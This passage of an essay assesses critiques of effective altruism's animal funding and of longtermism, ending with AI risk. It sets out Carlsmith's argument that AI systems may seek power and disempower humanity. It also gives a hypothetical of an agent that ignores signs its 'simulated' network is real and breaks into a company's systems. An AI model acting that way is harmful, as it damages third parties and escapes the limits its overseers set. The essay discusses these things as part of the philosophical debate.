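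Michele Simon's doubts about meat substitutes raise a similar problem, since sales of the substitutes are easy to count. In her review, Radzin explains how those sales could rise along with meat eating. A family with one vegetarian child might once have gone to a pasta restaurant, where most of them would have eaten little meat. Once Burger King sells a meat-free burger, they can all go there, and everyone but the child eats beef.

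### The $144 million inference

Krista Hiddema makes a much weaker argument. She points out that consumption of animal products rose while EA funders gave over $144 million to animal causes. This, she writes, "demonstrates that EA is not effective at achieving its purported goal of saving animals."

A rise in meat consumption after the grants doesn't show whether they helped. We also need the counterfactual, meaning how much people would have eaten without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country ate 100 units of meat before the grants and 117 afterwards. If it would have eaten 120 without them, the grants prevented 3 units, but if it would have eaten 116, they added 1. Much of the money also funded work with other aims. Cage-free campaigns try to improve hens' lives, not to reduce their number, and investment in cultured meat won't have its intended effect until somebody can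 sell the product cheaply.

EA charities should face the same test. The Humane League says it spends about 50 cents to spare one hen from a cage. It divides the cost of its cage-free work from 2015 to 2024 by the estimated number of hens affected by the corporate commitments it secured. In its short description of this calculation, it doesn't mention subtracting hens that companies would have uncaged anyway. If half the hens were in that group, the cost for each additional hen spared would be about a dollar. That would still be cheap, but estimates like this can depend heavily on a number nobody observes.

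### Crary's deeper claim

Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer answered the institutional critique in 2018, in a volume that Gruen edited. According to Crary, they accept that some EA work shows measurability bias. They think effective altruists should assess how tactics work "within and across social movements", using history and social, political and economic theory. They see the critique as a reason to apply EA's principles better, not to give them up.

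Crary's more basic objection is that describing what people do to one another requires concepts that already contain a judgement, such as "exploitation". Someone who set every value aside could record a slaughterhouse worker's wages and injuries but couldn't recognise that the company was exploiting him. Drawing on Iris Murdoch, Philippa Foot and other philosophers, she adds that seeing such things takes a trained sensitivity. A society may look free and equal to those at the top, and people who suffer under its arrangements are often the first to see otherwise. EA's detached reasoner, whom Adams also criticises, sets such sensitivities aside. Crary concludes that he therefore can't detect structural injustice, the harm that institutions do in their ordinary working, even with better measurements.

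Much of this is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. An outsider can learn to see exploitation by listening to workers or reading the social theory that Sebo and Singer recommend. Crary would probably say that the outsider has then given up his neutral standpoint. Perhaps he has, but he can still ask which of two campaigns would do more about the injustice he now sees, and he will need evidence to answer.

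Crary needs such evidence herself. She grants that welfare reforms may hasten the end of industrial farming, or may help it survive by affirming its principles. Which happens depends on how companies, shoppers and legislators respond, and moral sensitivity alone won't reveal that. Yet she calls it confused to judge attempts to transform society by their causal effects.

In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Pettigrew accepts the more modest claim that people in a community often know what will work there, as Sanders and de Lima do about food deserts. Some chapters, as he reads them, suggest that this knowledge reduces the need for the usual evidence of effectiveness. He disagrees, because the causes at work in a society are obscure even to the people it harms. He also thinks effective altruists spend too little effort asking people what they want, although GiveWell long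 championed GiveDirectly, which gives poor families cash to spend as they like.

### Reform or revolution

In the last numbered chapter, Gruen argues that EA has chosen to improve conditions within the social system through reform when the situation calls for a revolution to replace it. Pettigrew compares the dispute to Rosa Luxemburg's attack on the socialist Eduard Bernstein for abandoning revolution. If the system causes most of the suffering, reforms that make it more bearable may also make the system last longer.

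Gruen quotes MacAskill as saying that the EA community is unlikely to focus on rectifying injustice where other actions would do more good overall. She concludes that EA can't acknowledge injustice as bad. That doesn't follow, since a person can think injustice very bad and still think a child's death from malaria worse. But MacAskill does allow other goods to outweigh rectifying injustice, and someone who thinks justice comes first will reject that however good the estimates are.

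Pettigrew points out that expected value could favour the revolutionaries. Suppose a reform would certainly do an amount of good R, while a revolution has a probability p of doing a much greater good G and a probability q of doing harm L. The revolution has the higher expected value whenever pG − qL is greater than R. If G is 10,000 times R and there is no risk of harm, a chance slightly better than one in 10,000 is enough. An equal chance of equally great harm would cancel the expected benefit. Pettigrew thinks reformers and revolutionaries can reasonably disagree about these probabilities on present evidence. He suggests that effective altruists study the communes and other small alternative societies that radicals have built, though these still operate inside the existing system.

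Chappell (2023) argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that if the critics' evidence shows that pursuing systemic change is the better bet, EA's principles already support pursuing it. If the evidence doesn't show this, the critics have no grounds for calling it better. He adds that effective altruists have tried to estimate how bad human extinction would be, so the editors should explain why nobody could estimate the harms of racism.

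He is right about the principles, but the dilemma is a weaker defence of evaluators, who have to apply them with limited time and often leave out whatever they can't measure. If Pettigrew is right, the evidence also allows one donor to back the radicals and another not to. Chappell's comparison with extinction also supports the critics, because if guesswork is acceptable there, ACE could accept more of it from a group like the Good Food Fund.

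Chappell also attacks an inference in the editors' introduction. They write that EA supports some of the structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining" its efforts to do the most good. He replies that even the best structures cause some suffering, and that replacing a bad one may do more harm than good. His complaint that the contributors never weigh harms against gains is the most damaging reply to the book's argument about funding. By The Humane League's figure, $100,000 that went to cage-free work instead of an outreach programme spared 200,000 hens. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the money spared 20,000 hens. A critic who calls the transfer harmful needs to give at least a rough estimate of what the outreach programme would have achieved with the money, or explain why the number of hens spared shouldn't settle the matter.

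### How readers judged the evidence

Weltman thinks many of the book's objections are important, but he says the authors weaken them by hardly engaging with effective altruists' writing. He lists papers by Theron Pummer, Brian Berkey, Iason Gabriel and Amy Berg that the book never mentions, though many of them anticipate its objections. He says some contributors merely describe a position, such as giving too little to animal shelters, as if describing it refuted it. Crary's chapter is a partial exception, since it discusses several replies from effective altruists.

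The philosopher Dan Boscov-Ellen, writing for Oxford Public Philosophy, calls the book's case devastating. He says the value of work like Sanders's is "immediately obvious to the reader". That may be true, but evaluators have to choose between many projects of obvious value, and the dispute is about how they should choose.

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers who wants to abolish all animal use, attacks the book from the opposite direction in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*. He agrees that EA favours large corporate charities over women, people of colour and local activists, but says the animal movement had these faults long before EA. In his view, the contributors argue about who gets the money when they should be arguing about what it pays for. Since few of them demand abolition, he regards most of the essays as "just complaints about not getting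 funding." But his own case against welfare reform has the same flaw as Hiddema's inference. He notes that people use more animals than ever after some 200 years of animal welfare laws, but doesn't establish how animals would have fared without those laws. His disagreement with the contributors is also awkward for Crary, because he has the trained sensitivity of someone who has spent four decades in animal advocacy and still doesn't share their conclusions.

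Some of the most useful responses came from animal advocates within EA, in the comments on Lucchese's *Book Post* (2023). Emre Kaplan, whose organisation receives money from ACE, called measurability bias the book's strongest criticism and hoped for better ways to set priorities. But he thought the authors moved too quickly from "You can't measure all the impacts" to "Support my favourite thing".

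Kaplan quoted MacAskill on the activist Henry Spira, who campaigned against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. The campaign helped perhaps a dozen cats, so by a narrow calculation it was a waste of effort, but by Singer's account it was the animal liberation movement's first real win, and it created enormous momentum. MacAskill worried that EA culture left no room for such reasons. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, replied that advocates had tried symbolic actions for years without clearly helping farmed animals, and that donors outside EA already funded them. He also criticized EA's own large bets on plant-based and cultured meat, which he said had so far had little apparent impact. He argued that corporate welfare campaigns also build momentum, because they often win against large companies.

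## The argument about longtermism and AI risk

Effective altruists who hesitate to quantify the effects of a vegan outreach programme have nonetheless put numbers on human extinction. The best-known estimates come from Nick Bostrom, who supposed in a 2013 article that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is therefore worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

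The Munich research centre global dis:connect quotes a less cautious version of the argument, in which cutting the risk by just 10^-20 is worth 10^20 lives. This requires at least 10^40 future lives, far more than Earth could support.

*A case against strong longtermism*, a post by a critic within EA, compares such sums with ordinary charity. It uses an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that donations to GiveWell's top charities save one life per $4,000. If 10^24 future lives are at stake, spending the entire GDP of the United States to cut the risk by 0.0000000000005 per cent would be just as cost-effective. The critic thinks this is a reason to reject strong longtermism.

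Bostrom's multiplication is correct, so anyone who rejects the result has to reject one of his premises:

1. A future life counts as much as a present one.
2. Adding a happy person to the world makes it better.
3. The future will be good on balance.
4. People can tell which projects lower the risk of extinction.
5. Expected value is the right guide even when the probabilities are tiny.

The number is large mainly because of the second premise. Many people instead hold what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that what matters is how well people's lives go, not how many people there are. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly for the eight billion people now alive, and Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk is worth 80 lives, as many as bed nets could save for $320,000.

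### The coda

Adams, Crary and Gruen respond to longtermism in the coda, which is titled "Future-oriented Effective Altruism: What's wrong with longtermism?" in the publisher's table of contents and Schweitzer Online's listing. Crary cites it in her 2023 article as "Effective Altruism and Future Humans", probably a working title, since the article and the book came out within months of each other.

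Crary and the reviewers give only an outline of what the coda argues. Crary calls the longtermist account of animals "particularly objectionable" and refers readers to the coda for a short discussion of it. Chappell, who disliked almost the whole book, says the coda mentions longtermism only to sneer at it, without engaging with the ideas. Weltman finds longtermism more objectionable in practice than anything else in EA, but also says the coda, which is entirely about longtermism, covers it only "in very broad terms".

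Adams doesn't appear to have written about AI on her own. The closest thing to a statement from her is the coda, which she wrote with two co-authors. Crary alone made the later and much more detailed case against AI companies.

### Animals in the long-term future

Other philosophers have developed the objection about animals further. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, a chapter of the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), observe that almost everything written on the subject refers to humans. The projects longtermists propose, such as preventing extinction and settling other planets, are also meant to benefit humans. O'Brien (2024) argues that the basic case for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to people, and Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, want longtermists to care about all sentient beings. Adams's concept of the absent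 referent fits this neglect well, whether or not the coda uses the term, because a phrase like "humanity's potential" leaves billions of future farmed animals unmentioned.

Counting farmed animals could reverse Bostrom's result. Suppose, with invented figures, that each future human life is worth 1, and that feeding each person takes 20 farmed animals whose lives are bad enough to be worth −0.1 each. The total for each person is then 1 − 2 = −1, and the same small cut in extinction risk is worth minus a hundred million. *Optimistic longtermism is terrible for animals* raises a similar worry about MacAskill's hopeful view of the future.

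A longtermist can answer that human survival matters for animals too, because humans are the only beings known to be capable of trying to make the future good or just. This is a fair answer to the charge that longtermists don't care about animals. But it depends on people using their growing power to help animals, and so far they have used much of it to build factory farms.

Some effective altruists now study what advanced AI will mean for animals, which partly answers the coda. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* considers whether AI could greatly expand animal welfare work. It also warns that projects designed for a fairly normal world may have little time to produce results before AI transforms that world, so funding them may amount to betting that AI will develop slowly.

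These researchers take the future of animals seriously, but Adams and her colleagues would still object that they treat animals as quantities to optimise. The research could also worsen the critics' dispute with effective altruists over funding. A sanctuary or a church-based vegan group may need decades to change how people eat, and a donor who expects AI to transform farming in ten years has a new reason not to fund either.

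### Long shots

Two chapters by other contributors also discuss longtermism. In chapter 6, Matthew Halteman asks what "long shots" cost people in the present. He writes that a reasonable person could find the cost of "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years" too high and suspect that the millions would do more good elsewhere. According to Weltman, Halteman also notes that much of this money goes to highly educated, affluent people.

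Halteman adds that the same person might think it wise to spend something on reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, and that disadvantaged communities of the future have interests too. He wants donors to back some different long shots, including Black vegan advocacy, universities and churches. According to PhilPeople's abstract of the chapter, he sees value in parts of EA's method.

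Chappell at first quoted Halteman as asserting that it is "morally ill-advised" to put tens of millions into such technology while neglecting injustice now. Halteman pointed out that his sentence began "One might object that", and Chappell apologised and cut the passage from his review. Another reader found the mistake understandable, because Halteman goes on to support the objection for several paragraphs. Halteman cheerfully admitted to being a little confused himself about what he was doing in the essay.

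His figure of fifty years already looks too long, since AI companies were reporting misaligned behaviour in their own models by 2026. This weakens the contrast between a distant danger and present needs, but a dollar spent on AI still can't go to a vegan programme in Baltimore or anywhere else.

In chapter 15, John Sanbonmatsu is far less conciliatory. He argues that EA is closely tied to capitalism and encourages reification, a Marxist term for treating living beings and the relationships between them as things. He thinks effective altruists are wrong to name global health, factory farming and existential threats as the biggest problems, because capitalism makes the world's poor ill. He predicts that they will keep reporting progress against malaria until the whole system collapses, billions starve and all animal life is gone.

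So Sanbonmatsu also believes that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction is coming, but he disagrees with Bostrom about the cause. His forecast needs evidence as much as any forecast about AI does.

Pettigrew similarly says that longtermists and revolutionaries both recommend very slightly increasing an extraordinarily small chance of a long and happy future. A critic who objects to staking money on tiny probabilities should therefore also be uneasy about a revolution that is unlikely to succeed. Sanbonmatsu could reply that collapse is nearly certain under capitalism, which would make revolution the only sensible bet, but he would then have to defend that prediction.

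Pettigrew also criticizes how longtermists choose which futures to consider. To calculate an expected value, they first have to list the ways the future might go, and the futures they discuss most come from a few prominent people or from science fiction. Nobody has shown that these are a fair sample. If the list includes galactic colonies and extinction by AI but leaves out a future with factory farms on several planets, the calculation will overstate the value of human survival. He suggests that effective altruists learn from liberation movements, artists and novelists, who have spent more time imagining different societies.

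### Crary on climate change and wealth

Crary discusses this at much greater length in her 2023 article than the coda does. She thinks the debate over neutrality is empty because it rests on the assumption that someone can judge whether more happy people would be better without knowing anything about the just or unjust relationships among them. If she is right, Bostrom's sum has no answer. Here she extends her objection to EA's detached method to people who don't exist yet.

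Crary also rejects a milder proposal from Peter Singer, who doubts that humanity is at a unique turning point. Singer says that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to improve the future, and will have done good even if the turning point never comes. Crary replies that a philosophy that offers no way to recognise unjust institutions is a poor guide to the future, even without the focus on extinction.

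Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Toby Ord writes that thirteen degrees would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds it appalling to ask whether warming would "only" kill billions when it is already killing and displacing people, many of them from Indigenous and other racialised groups that did little to cause it. She adds that MacAskill and Ord look for solutions in clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements, and say almost nothing about changing the economy. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities.

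*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to another critic, Émile Torres, asks readers to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. The distinction is useful here because MacAskill could be right about whether anyone would survive fifteen degrees of warming, which is a factual question, but wrong about how much the answer should matter.

Crary's best point on climate holds even if one accepts the longtermists' values. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from unaligned AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Suppose climate turmoil made governments careless enough to raise the AI risk from 10% to 11%. That increase would be ten times the direct risk from climate change.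 A longtermist could still argue that climate work already has plenty of funding and that the next dollar does more elsewhere, but she couldn't rank the two by their direct risks alone.

Crary also accuses longtermism of a racist strain. She cites Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary answers that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. The example does show a danger in judging lives by their effects on the distant future, since the richest people will often seem to have the largest effects.

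By Bostrom's calculation, killing a million people to cut extinction risk by 10^-8 would leave a net gain of 99 million lives. Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate anything like this, and the reply to Torres discusses limits on what longtermism can justify. A rule against killing would forbid such a plan, but it wouldn't help people who die because donors spent the money on something else, and those are the people Crary and Halteman have in mind. Crary says her argument applies equally to longtermists who call the future *a* priority and those who call it *the* priority, but this part applies much more strongly to the second group, since the first can also fund bed nets.

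Crary objects that longtermist foundations shape public life without answering to voters, and receive tax exemptions for doing so. She adds that rich donors get to see themselves as humanity's saviours while nobody asks how they became rich. She says much the same of other large foundations, so this is a serious objection to private philanthropy in general. Her claim that longtermists can't examine institutions is too strong. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) propose judging institutions partly by their very long-term effects, and think the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. But such a research agenda doesn't show that the donors will fund anything that threatens their own position.

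### Moral cover for AI companies

In her 2026 Oxford Union speech, *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary compared AI companies that claim to safeguard humanity with oil companies that advertise their help for polar bears. She gave the full argument that year in an inaugural lecture at the New School, which Public Seminar published, and again in April in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

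The companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match human intelligence in all or most domains. Longtermists say building AGI may be the most important and most dangerous project in history. Compared with those stakes, exploited workers, biased systems and data centres' energy use look minor. Crary concludes that longtermism gives the companies a moral excuse for the harm they do now. The abstract of her Dublin lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy calls longtermists "complicit in serious harms".

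She supports this by pointing to longtermism's history and funding. In the 1990s Bostrom joined an email list of transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome ageing and other biological limits. When he introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he had in mind threats to humanity's chance of becoming posthuman. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls EA a Trojan horse for transhumanism. Elon Musk said that "Astronomical Waste" was probably the most important paper ever written. The Future of Life Institute, which Crary counts as longtermist, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

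All this shows that longtermists and technology billionaires like each other's ideas and that money has passed between them, but not that the companies would have met more resistance otherwise. Crary herself says that the industry has moved from worrying about AI to celebrating it since Trump returned to office, and a company that sees no great danger in AGI has less use for philosophers who worry about it.

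The longtermists' calculations are also a poor justification for what the companies are doing. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. Anyone who believed that would tell AI companies to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Crary describes as the extreme case among those who fear AI, wants governments to halt the research. His position fits poorly with her claim that such people think building AGI matters more than justice and the environment.

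Still, a company can use part of the longtermist argument and ignore the rest. An executive can repeat that AGI matters more than anything and add that his company is the one to build it safely. Crary makes a stronger case about this selective use than about what longtermism implies.

### AI risk without Bostrom's premises

Even if Crary has refuted longtermism, AI might still be dangerous. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this in six steps: (1) people will become able to build AI systems that plan and act very skillfully; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power; (5) they will gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. In a 2021 report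 with the same argument, Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The first five steps are about engineering, incentives and power, and the value of the long-term future matters only in the sixth, where Carlsmith judges how bad the outcome would be. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, which Carlsmith doesn't assume, cutting the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save an expected eight million people now alive. Someone who holds the intuition of neutrality, or who cares only about her own children, could think that worth paying for. She would need Bostrom's premises only to justify putting AI ahead of everything else when the chance of helping was one in a billion.

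Crary makes a separate objection that would weaken Carlsmith's first step. She says that language models seem to speak meaningfully because they track how often expressions occur in their data. To improve themselves and set off explosive progress, they would need agency, which she defines as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She sees no clear reason to expect this of language models, and calls the faith that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

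By late 2026, language models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent could do harm without reflecting on anything. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network and tell it that everything it meets is simulated, when a configuration error has in fact connected it to the internet. If the model disregards signs that its surroundings are real and continues, it could break into a real company's systems.

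Crary could say that such a model still lacks agency in her sense, and the example gives her some support, because a reflective agent would stop to ask whether it should go on once the simulation began to look real. But Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that plan and pursue goals, and a system that does this without such reflection is more dangerous. The example falls well short of his later steps, since the model is carrying out an assigned task and doesn't seek lasting power. It does show how a language model could do real damage as an agent without meeting Crary's definition of one.
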